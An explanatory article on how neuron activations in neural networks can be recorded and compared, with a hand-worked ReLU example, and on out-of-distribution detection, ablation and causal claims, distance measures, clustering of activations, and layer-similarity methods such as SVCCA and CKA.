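# Neuron activation patterns across layers and what they show about how a network reaches its predictions

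## How a network turns an input into a prediction

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into a prediction, such as the name of the object in the photograph or the next word of the sentence. It passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron has a single value, called its activation. Anyone with access to the inside of the network can record these values. The list of activations for a chosen set of neurons on one input is called an activation vector. Researchers use these vectors to compare how a network processes different inputs, to detect inputs unlike anything in its training data, and to investigate why it made a particular prediction. They disagree about how fully activations explain a prediction.

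### Neurons, layers and class scores

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain the calculation for high-school students. For a neuron with incoming values a₁, a₂ and so on, it reads:

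activation = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the w's are the weights and b is the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A bias of −5 therefore acts as a threshold, keeping the neuron at zero until the weighted sum exceeds 5. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, adding layers would be pointless, because any stack of them would reduce to a single weighted sum.

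The input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, enters at the first layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the last of them is the penultimate layer. The final layer uses the penultimate layer's activations to compute one number per class, called the class score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A function called softmax often converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

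During training, a program runs the network on many examples with known answers and adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to bring the predictions closer to those answers. In an ordinary network, the weights and biases then stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. Any difference in how the network processes two inputs must therefore appear in the activations.

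### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input (2, 1), the first neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 and the second computes 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. For the input (1, 4), the first neuron's sum is −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron's value is 4, so the output is again 4. The table also shows what happens for each input when x₂ goes up by one.

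| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both outputs are 4, but the activations, (1, 2) and (0, 4), show that the network reached them in different ways. Both neurons contribute to the first output, while only h₂ contributes to the second. Which neurons are on determines the formula the network applies, and here the same small change to the input lowers one output and raises the other. With two neurons and every weight in view, a person can also work out what the difference in activations means. With millions of neurons, it is far from obvious that a difference in activations amounts to a difference in reasons, or that anyone could read the reason off the values.

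The most active neurons are not always the most important, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights as well as its activation. For the input (2, 1), h₂ is twice as active as h₁, but each adds 2 to the output because the weight on h₁ is twice as large. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that high activations correspond to a higher impact on later layers and on the output. This holds for a single neuron with fixed weights, which passes on twice as much when its activation doubles, but not as a comparison between neurons.

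### Channels, attention and hidden states

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network has a small set of weights, called a filter, which the network applies to every patch of the image. This produces a grid of values, called a channel, with high values wherever a patch matches the filter. Each layer has many channels, and in most designs the number grows with depth. The classifier VGG-16 has 512 in the last of its 13 convolutional layers. Researchers often treat a whole channel as one neuron, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts both neurons and channels as basic units of a network. To treat a channel as one neuron, they reduce its grid to a single number. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) takes the average over all positions; another option is the peak value. A small object in one corner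 can produce a high peak and a low average, and neither number records where the object was.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Each layer adds to that vector through two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights. This lets "baseball" earlier in a text affect the vector for "bat". The MLP works on each token separately and contains neurons of the kind described above. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and applies a nonlinear function, often a smoother one than ReLU. The result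 determines how much of that neuron's own fixed vector the layer adds to the hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some image classifiers use the same design, with patches of the image as tokens.

A hidden state is also a list of numbers, but its entries are not neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for values that have just passed through the nonlinear function. It does so because no single axis of a purely linear representation is special. One can rotate the axes and reverse the rotation in the next set of weights without changing any output. The nonlinear function rules this out for MLP neurons because it acts on each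 one separately. An individual neuron is therefore more promising to interpret than an individual entry of a hidden state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network produces scores for any input it receives, including unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Suppose a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs taken in daylight. A photograph of a bicycle is unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class. The classifier has no score for bicycles, so it will still score either cat or dog highest. A photograph of a dog in fog at night is unfamiliar because the conditions are new, even though the class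 is known.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift and a change of conditions within known classes covariate shift. A good classifier should still recognise the dog in the fog, but it should give no answer for the bicycle. Experiments often mix the two kinds of shift, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) criticises the standard tests for not specifying which kind they are meant to capture. This can mislead anyone who compares activations. If the bicycles come from a different collection of photographs than the cats and dogs, unusual activations may reflect the camera or the framing as much as the new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a set of images from new classes that keeps such other changes to a minimum.

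A detector of unfamiliar inputs computes a score for each input, for instance from the network's activations, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret the AUROC as a probability, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The unfamiliar input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

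The AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so it is unaffected by how common unfamiliar inputs are. This is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who wants to use one. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 10% of familiar ones gives 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tries to address this with a measure that penalises poor separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

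### Occurring together, forecasting and causing

Suppose a neuron is active every time a classifier answers "dog". We might conclude that the activation occurs together with the answer, that it can be used to predict the answer, or that it causes the answer, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

It is easiest to show that a neuron's activation and the network's answer occur together, but this can happen by chance. If 4,096 neurons switched on and off at random, about four of them would match the network's answers on ten images perfectly. To show that the activation predicts the answer, the match has to hold on inputs that weren't used to find the neuron, which rules out most such coincidences. Showing that the activation causes the answer requires changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. The simplest way to do this is ablation, which sets a neuron's activation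 to zero or to its average value.

A neuron can predict a network's output without affecting it. If the tiny network had a third hidden neuron, h₃, with the same incoming weights and bias as h₂ but an outgoing weight of zero, h₃ would equal h₂ on every input and predict the output equally well. Setting h₃ to zero would never change the output, whereas setting h₂ to zero for the input (1, 4) would change it from 4 to 0. Because the two activations are always identical, no number of recordings could distinguish the neurons; that requires intervening on them or inspecting their outgoing weights.

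*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung, association, covers whether two things occur together and whether one predicts the other. The next rung, intervention, covers whether one causes the other. The paper's example is a language model that refuses some requests. If its activations in some layer predict refusal, then information about refusal is available in that layer, but an earlier layer may be causing both the activations and the refusal. A successful intervention shows only that the change alters refusals under the conditions of the test, and other mechanisms may also produce refusals.

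In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel responded strongly to airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the training labels. A threshold on the channel's peak value separated airplanes from other objects in new photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where chance would be 50%. This result shows that the channel's activation helps predict what a photograph contains, but it does not show whether the network's answers depend on the channel. To test whether answers depend on particular channels, the team used ablation, which sets a channel's output to zero. Ablating 4 of the 512 channels in one layer cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Ablating the 20 most important channels cut it to 53.5%, while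 accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed.

In other networks, the activations that best reveal the answer are not always the ones that affect it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examined a transformer that counts objects in simple images. In the final layers, a small classifier could read the correct count from the hidden states of the patches containing objects more than 90% of the time. Yet when the researchers replaced those hidden states with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. The classifier did much worse in the middle layers, but the same replacement there could change the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covered only one network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that this mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

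Attention patterns can predict which rule a network will follow even when they hinder it from following that rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: count whether opening and closing parentheses are equal in number, or check that they nest properly. Unfamiliar strings such as "))((" revealed which rule a network followed. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, many networks with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule better than before, so their attention had been hindering the rule it predicted. The experiment concerned attention and compared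 one network with another, so it does not settle what a neuron's activation reveals about a single answer. It does suggest that testing for a cause only on familiar inputs can miss large effects, because the same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones.

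## Recording and comparing activation vectors

The tiny network's activations are (1, 2) for the input (2, 1) and (0, 4) for the input (1, 4). The distance between them depends on which values we record and which distance measure we use. These choices can limit what a comparison shows. For example, some measures ignore the overall strength of the activations, so a researcher who relies on one of them cannot detect that an unfamiliar input activates the usual neurons more weakly.

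### What goes into the vector

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, observe that distance-based detectors typically use the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this layer gives 2,048 values per image. Earlier layers are harder to interpret. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, found fewer groups of images with similar activations in early layers than in later ones. They suggest that early layers respond to colours and line segments, which few images share in the same combination.

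**Before or after the nonlinear function.** The tiny network has the same activations, (0, 4), for the inputs (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.6), and so gives the same output. The weighted sums before ReLU are (−3, 4) and (−0.2, 4), so the first neuron is close to switching on for the second input but not for the first. Yahiaoui and colleagues record the values before the nonlinear function, which preserves such differences. The differences may help to spot an unusual input, but they cannot help to explain the prediction, because the next layer receives only the activations, which are identical here.

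Two images can look similar or different depending on how a channel's activations are summarized across positions. Suppose a channel has four positions, with values 8, 0, 0, 0 for one image and 2, 2, 2, 2 for another. The mean is 2 for both, but the maximum is 8 for the first and 2 for the second, and the channel is active at 25% of positions in the first and 100% in the second. Bäuerle and colleagues compared four summaries: the maximum, the minimum with the maximum, the mean, and the mean with the standard deviation. In an early layer of the classifier Inception V3, the maximum grouped product-style images on an artificial white background with photographs that merely contained something white. The mean separated the images with artificial backgrounds but split them into three groups, while the mean with the standard deviation put most of them in one.

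The final token's hidden state is the natural choice for studying a language model's next prediction, because the network computes the prediction from it. An average over all tokens represents the text more evenly. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) uses such an average to turn each sentence into a single vector of 2,880 numbers from the language model GPT-OSS-20B. But averages hide brief spikes. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one of twenty tokens and 0 on the rest has the same average as a neuron that stays at 0.5. In the last layer, the average also includes earlier tokens' hidden states, which don't affect the next-token prediction because there is no later layer to pass their information to the final token.

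**Scale.** The size of a neuron's activations is partly arbitrary. If we doubled the incoming weights and bias of h₁ and halved its outgoing weight, the tiny network would give the same output for every input. But h₁ would be twice as large, and the cosine similarity (defined below) between the activations for (2, 1) and (1, 4) would fall from 0.89 to 0.71. Bäuerle and colleagues remove such differences by dividing each neuron's activations by the largest absolute value it reaches on any input. This keeps zero at zero, so an inactive neuron still looks inactive. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which moves the zero point. A drawback of both methods is that a neuron that hardly affects the output counts as much as one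 the output depends on.

A researcher can keep a separate vector for each layer or join the layers into one long vector. Separate vectors show the layer at which two inputs begin to differ. One long vector allows a single comparison, but a layer with many neurons or large values may dominate it. Yahiaoui and colleagues join three summaries of every channel in several layers (the fraction of positions active, the minimum and the maximum) and add the penultimate layer. They first divide each layer's list of minima, each layer's list of maxima and the penultimate vector by its own length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This stops large values in one layer from dominating the comparison, but it also removes the strength of the layer's response to the individual input. Dividing each neuron by its largest value over all inputs would not remove it.

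### Four ways to compare two inputs

Let a and b be the activation vectors of two inputs, with entries aᵢ and bᵢ. **Euclidean distance** is ordinary straight-line distance:

distance = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

It adds up the differences without regard to whether they come from a stronger response by the same neurons or from a response by different ones. **Cosine similarity** depends only on the angle between the vectors:

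similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (length of a × length of b)

**Cosine similarity** is 1 if one vector is a positive multiple of the other. After ReLU, it can also be 0, which happens when no neuron is active for both inputs. **Hamming distance** counts the neurons that are on for one input and off for the other, regardless of how strongly they are on.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares how two inputs distribute their activation over the neurons. Each vector is first divided by its sum, so that its entries become shares that add up to one. If the test input has shares pᵢ and the reference has shares qᵢ, then:

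divergence = Σpᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A term with pᵢ = 0 counts as zero, and the result is zero only if all the shares match. Ponde and colleagues use this formula to compare an image with the average activations of a class.

In the tiny network, the reference input (2, 1) produces activations (1, 2), while (1, 4) produces (0, 4) and (4, 1) produces (3, 4). The Euclidean distance from the reference activations is √(1 + 4) for (1, 4) and √(4 + 4) for (4, 1). For the divergence, the reference's shares are 1/3 and 2/3. The shares for (1, 4) are 0 and 1, which gives ln(1 ÷ 2/3), or 0.41. The shares for (4, 1) are 3/7 and 4/7, which gives 0.02.

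| Measure | (1, 4), activations (0, 4) | (4, 1), activations (3, 4) | Nearer to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 2.83 | (1, 4) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.98 | (4, 1) |
| Hamming distance | 1 | 0 | (4, 1) |
| Divergence from the reference | 0.41 | 0.02 | (4, 1) |

Euclidean distance disagrees with the other three measures because (3, 4) is a stronger response than (1, 2) with roughly the same balance between the neurons. Rescaling individual neurons would not change the Euclidean ranking, because both inputs differ from the reference by 2 on h₂ and (4, 1) differs by more on h₁. Neither answer is wrong. The input (1, 4) has the same output as the reference, 4, whereas (4, 1) has an output of 10. But (4, 1) has the same neurons switched on as the reference, so the network applies the same formula to (4, 1) and the reference.

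The divergence also depends on its direction. If we measure the reference against (1, 4) rather than the other way round, one term divides 1/3 by zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Ponde and colleagues add 0.00000001 to the denominator to prevent this. Here that would give about 5.5, but adding 0.0001 would give about 2.4, so the result would depend mostly on an arbitrary constant. Exact zeros should be less common in their references, which are averages over 100 images. When comparing two classes, they average the divergences in both directions.

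### Comparing an input with a group

Often the question is whether an input resembles a whole group, such as the training images of dogs. The simplest answer is its distance from the group's average, but this disregards how much the group varies. **Mahalanobis distance** takes the variation into account:

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the group's mean vector and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes the measure as Euclidean distance after a linear change of coordinates that evens out the noise. A deviation counts for less in directions where the group varies more.

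Suppose a group has the mean (1, 2), each neuron has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two neurons is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is then 2.05 for the activations (3, 4) and 6.73 for (0, 4). The second distance is larger because one neuron has fallen while the other has risen. By Euclidean distance, (0, 4) is closer to the mean than (3, 4).

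The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. With 100 images and 2,048 neurons, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula needs some simplification. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe one method that estimates a single covariance matrix for all classes and a separate mean for each. They point out that this assumes each class forms a roughly ellipsoidal cloud and that all the clouds have a similar shape, which may not hold in a deep network.

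**Nearest-neighbour** methods make no such assumption. They store the vectors of many reference inputs and measure the distance from a new input's vector to the closest one, or to the k-th closest. If the tiny network's reference set contains the activations (1, 2) and (0, 5), the activations (0, 4) are only 1 away from their nearest neighbour. Their distance from the mean of the set, (0.5, 3.5), is irrelevant because no reference input has activations like the mean. The results still depend on the properties of the chosen distance, usually Euclidean or cosine. The method also ignores all reference vectors beyond the closest neighbours, and it needs more storage as the reference set grows.

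### Strength, spread and the choice of axes

Dividing a vector by its sum or its length discards the overall strength of the response. The activations (1, 2) and (0.5, 1) have the same shares, 1/3 and 2/3, so their divergence is 0, their cosine similarity is 1 and their Hamming distance is 0. Yet the tiny network would output 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If an unfamiliar input activates the usual neurons at half their usual strength, these three measures show no difference from the usual response. Euclidean distance does reflect the change, but it combines differences in strength with differences in the balance between neurons. A researcher can separate the two by reporting each vector's length alongside the cosine similarity. The lengths of (1, 2), (0, 4) and (3, 4) are 2.24, 4 and 5.

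Averages also discard information. Suppose two inputs in one group have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), and two inputs in another have (1, 3) and (3, 1). Both groups have the mean (2, 2), so any distance between their means is zero. But the two neurons rise and fall together in the first group, while in the second group one neuron rises as the other falls. Plotting each neuron separately wouldn't reveal this difference either, because each neuron takes the values 1 and 3 once in both groups.

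This limits tools that look at one neuron at a time. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents one that plots how each neuron's activations are distributed over all images of a class and marks the values for a single image. In its example, changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat made a network classify it as a dog, although the photograph's activations were quite unlike those of most dog images. Such a plot can show that an image has unusual values on particular neurons, but not that it combines ordinary values in an unusual way. For this reason, Ponde and colleagues also compare covariance matrices. They divide the size of the difference between two groups' matrices by the average size of the matrices. The result is 0 for identical matrices and 1.41 for the two groups above. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the group labels 1,000 times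 and recompute the result each time.

The measures also differ in whether they depend on the axes. If we rotate the tiny network's two activation axes by 45 degrees, (1, 2) becomes (−0.71, 2.12), (0, 4) becomes (−2.83, 2.83) and (3, 4) becomes (−0.71, 4.95). The Euclidean distances are still 2.24 and 2.83 and the cosine similarities still 0.89 and 0.98, because rotations preserve distances and angles, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains. The Hamming distance between inputs (2, 1) and (1, 4), however, drops from 1 to 0, since all three activation vectors now have a negative first coordinate and a positive second one. The divergence is no longer defined, because a share cannot be negative.

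| Measure | Doubling one input's activations | Rescaling one neuron for all inputs | Rotating the axes for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Cosine similarity | No change | Changes | No change |
| Mahalanobis distance, with covariance recalculated | Changes | No change | No change |
| Hamming distance | No change | No change | Can change |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | No change | Changes | Changes or becomes undefined |

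A measure that depends on the axes is hard to justify for hidden states, because their axes are arbitrary. Hidden states also contain negative values, so the divergence can't be applied to them directly. Ponde and colleagues therefore sort each entry's values over many sentences into 50 bins and compare the resulting histograms. This avoids negative shares, but it still treats each coordinate separately and can compare only groups of sentences. For neurons, dependence on the axes can be an advantage, because which neurons are on is determined by the network's calculation, not by our choice of coordinates.

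### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Even where the axes are meaningful, a single coordinate may not have a single meaning, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars and another responds to cars and fish. A cat then produces the activations (1, 0), a car (1, 1) and a fish (0, 1). Two neurons can represent three things this way, but the first neuron's activation alone doesn't show whether the image contains a cat or a car. The two activations together distinguish them, unless the image contains both a cat and a fish, which also produces (1, 1).

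It is therefore risky to conclude from a shared active neuron that the network found the same thing in two inputs. Hamming distance counts the cat and the car as agreeing on the first neuron, although the neuron is on for unrelated reasons. Measures that use the whole vector have the same problem. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between the cat and the car but 0 between the cat and the fish, and nothing about the animals or the car explains the difference. These values partly reflect how the network fits its information into a limited number of neurons.

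Conversely, the information a network uses may be spread over many neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) studied a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer with 512 neurons, they kept only 25 directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. They also approximated the 20 most useful directions with 100 individual neurons, chosen for their importance to those directions, but accuracy was lower than with the directions themselves. They infer that each direction draws on at least five neurons on average. Reading one neuron at a time would miss much of the information in that layer.

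### Grouping inputs with similar activations

If single neurons are ambiguous, one alternative is to find inputs that produce similar activations across a whole layer. Bäuerle and colleagues do this for one layer at a time. They run a set of images through the network, summarise each channel, usually by its mean, and scale each neuron by its largest absolute value. A clustering algorithm then uses Euclidean distance to find dense regions of at least five images. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance and can leave images ungrouped. A person looks at the images in each group and tries to name what they have in common. The grouping doesn't use the network's predictions or the images' labels.

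In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the first convolutional layer already produced separate groups for 1s that lean left, lean right or stand upright. In ResNet-50, a photograph of a moving van belonged to a group of objects in nature in one layer, a group of vehicles in a later layer and a group of moving vans at the output. Eight machine-learning practitioners who saw the groups without their names mostly suggested similar names. Their agreement suggests that people find the groups coherent but, as Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network uses the features people named.

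In a late layer of a version of ResNet-50, the method also found a group of photographs of people holding fish, and some of the groups of fish at the output contained no fish under water. Almost all training photographs of one species, the tench, show someone holding the fish, so the network may have learned to recognise the angler instead of the fish. But it would also produce this group if it recognised the fish and people happened to be in the pictures. The groups can point to such a shortcut, but confirming it would require testing the network on pictures that show fish and people separately.

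Tuononen and colleagues could not find a public version of the software, so they rebuilt the method. With the recommended settings on ResNet-50, it left between 73% and 95% of 12,832 photographs ungrouped, a figure the original study didn't report. A different rule for selecting clusters reduced this share. They also applied the method to a network that decodes radio signals. When they adjusted the settings to leave few signals ungrouped, nearly all the signals fell into one large group. A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. Some layers may therefore have no distinct groups, and a few clear examples reveal little about the many other inputs.

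### Comparing layers and networks

The measures so far compare inputs within one layer, but comparing two layers or two networks is a different problem. Klabunde and colleagues arrange a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. This reference calls a row an activation vector, while Raghu and colleagues use that term for a column, which contains one neuron's activations over a whole dataset. The earlier measures compare rows of a single matrix. Comparing two layers requires a matrix for each, computed on the same inputs, and neuron 5 in one need not correspond to neuron 5 in the other.

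**Representational similarity analysis**, a method from neuroscience, compares layers without matching their neurons. Nili and colleagues describe calculating the distance between every pair of inputs in each layer, then checking whether the two sets of distances agree. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, emphasises that this works even between a brain region and a computer model. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the distances, because distances in one system may not be proportional to those in another.

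For the inputs (2, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1), the raw distances are 3.16 between the first and second, 2 between the first and third, and 4.24 between the second and third. The corresponding distances in the hidden layer are 2.24, 2.83 and 3. When we compare these distances two at a time, two of the three comparisons have the same order in both layers and one is reversed. Kendall's τ is the number of comparisons that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total, which here is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The reversal occurs because the input closest to (2, 1) is (4, 1) in the raw data but (1, 4) in the hidden layer.

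**SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) measures the similarity of two layers by matching directions in their activations. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variation in its activations. They then find the combinations of these directions in one layer that correlate best with combinations in the other, and average the correlations to get the similarity. Stretching or skewing a layer's activations hardly changes the result, which they consider desirable because the next layer's weights could undo such a change.

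Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that a measure unaffected by every reversible linear change is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. It then gives the same score to practically any such layer. They also argue that the relative size of the directions is informative, since networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large directions. They propose **centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which is unaffected by rotation and overall scale but not by stretching some directions more than others. In its simplest form, X and Y are the two matrices after subtracting each column's mean:

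CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large if neurons in one layer vary together with neurons in the other, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the same three inputs, CKA between the raw inputs and the hidden layer is 0.82.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. But all the measures were reasonably accurate on transformers, so the size of CKA's advantage depends on the kind of network.

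CKA can be high even for unrelated layers. When a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs, random activation vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each input resembles only itself. Two such layers have almost the same pattern of similarities, although neither contains any information about the other. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this effect inflates CKA roughly in proportion to the ratio of neurons to inputs. Researchers who report only the highest score among all pairs of layers inflate it further, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

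One way to correct a similarity score such as CKA for chance is to shuffle which row of one matrix goes with which row of the other, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. This correction was tested on 204 pairs of image and language models, for which earlier work had reported that more capable models have more similar activations. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based on nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. It counts how many of an input's ten closest neighbours are the same in both models, and with 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would share only about 1% of them. As capability increased, the models thus became more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but there was little evidence that the distances matched.

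CKA also has its own correction, a debiased version that largely removes the false similarity between random activations, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). But *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that no estimator of CKA is entirely free of bias, and that dividing by the overall scale increases the number of inputs needed for an accurate result. The 0.82 for the tiny network is based on three inputs, so it illustrates the formula but is not evidence that the two layers are alike.

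## On/off patterns and the calculation they fix

An on/off pattern records only whether each neuron is active (1) or not (0). But in a network made only of weighted sums and ReLU, the full pattern determines the exact formula for computing the output from the input.

### From a pattern to a formula

Once we know which neurons are on, we can drop ReLU from the calculation, because it leaves their sums unchanged and sets all the others to zero. If both neurons of the tiny network are on, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so:

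output = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1

If h₁ is off, its term disappears and the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The network has four patterns, each with its own formula.

| Pattern (h₁, h₂) | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |
| (0, 1) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| (1, 0) | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| (0, 0) | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

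Raising x₂ by one lowered the output for the input (2, 1) but raised it for (1, 4) because the slope for x₂ is −1 in the first formula and +1 in the second.

The same substitution works at any depth. Yahiaoui and colleagues write each layer's ReLU as a matrix D with the layer's on/off bits along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two hidden layers, the output is Ax + c, where x is the input, c is a constant that also depends on the pattern, and:

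A = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

The weight matrices W are the same for every input. Only the D's vary, so two inputs with the same pattern have the same A and c.

### What changes when one neuron flips

The slopes for the patterns (1, 1) and (0, 1) are (3, −1) and (1, 1). They differ by (2, −2), or 2(1, −1), which is the outgoing weight of h₁ times its incoming weights. Yahiaoui and colleagues prove more generally that flipping one neuron changes A by a matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The flip changes one diagonal entry of one D, so the change in A is a column (how strongly the neuron affects each output) times a row (how the neuron's sum depends on each input).

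With a single output, A has only one row, so the lemma is trivial. Suppose instead that the tiny network has two class scores, s₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and s₂ = h₂ − h₁. Their slopes are (3, −1) and (0, 2) when both neurons are on, and both are (1, 1) when only h₂ is on. The differences are (2, −2) and (−1, 1), which are both multiples of (1, −1), so the change in A has rank one. The rank is zero if off neurons in later layers block every route from the flipped neuron to the output.

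Two patterns at a Hamming distance of k therefore have matrices whose difference has rank at most k. Yahiaoui and colleagues take a small Hamming distance to imply "subtle, low-dimensional differences". The lemma shows that the differences are low-dimensional, but not that they are subtle. If the outgoing weight of h₁ to the first score were 200 instead of 2, the same flip would change that score's slopes a hundred times as much, and the Hamming distance would still be 1. The output never jumps, because the two formulas for s₁ differ by 2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero on the line where h₁ switches and grows in size as the input moves away from that line.

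### Activation regions and linear regions

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) divides the input space in two ways. An **activation region** is the set of all inputs with a given pattern. A **linear region** is a connected set of inputs on which the network's output follows one linear formula, bounded by the places where the slopes change. Each activation region lies within a single linear region, but a linear region can contain several activation regions.

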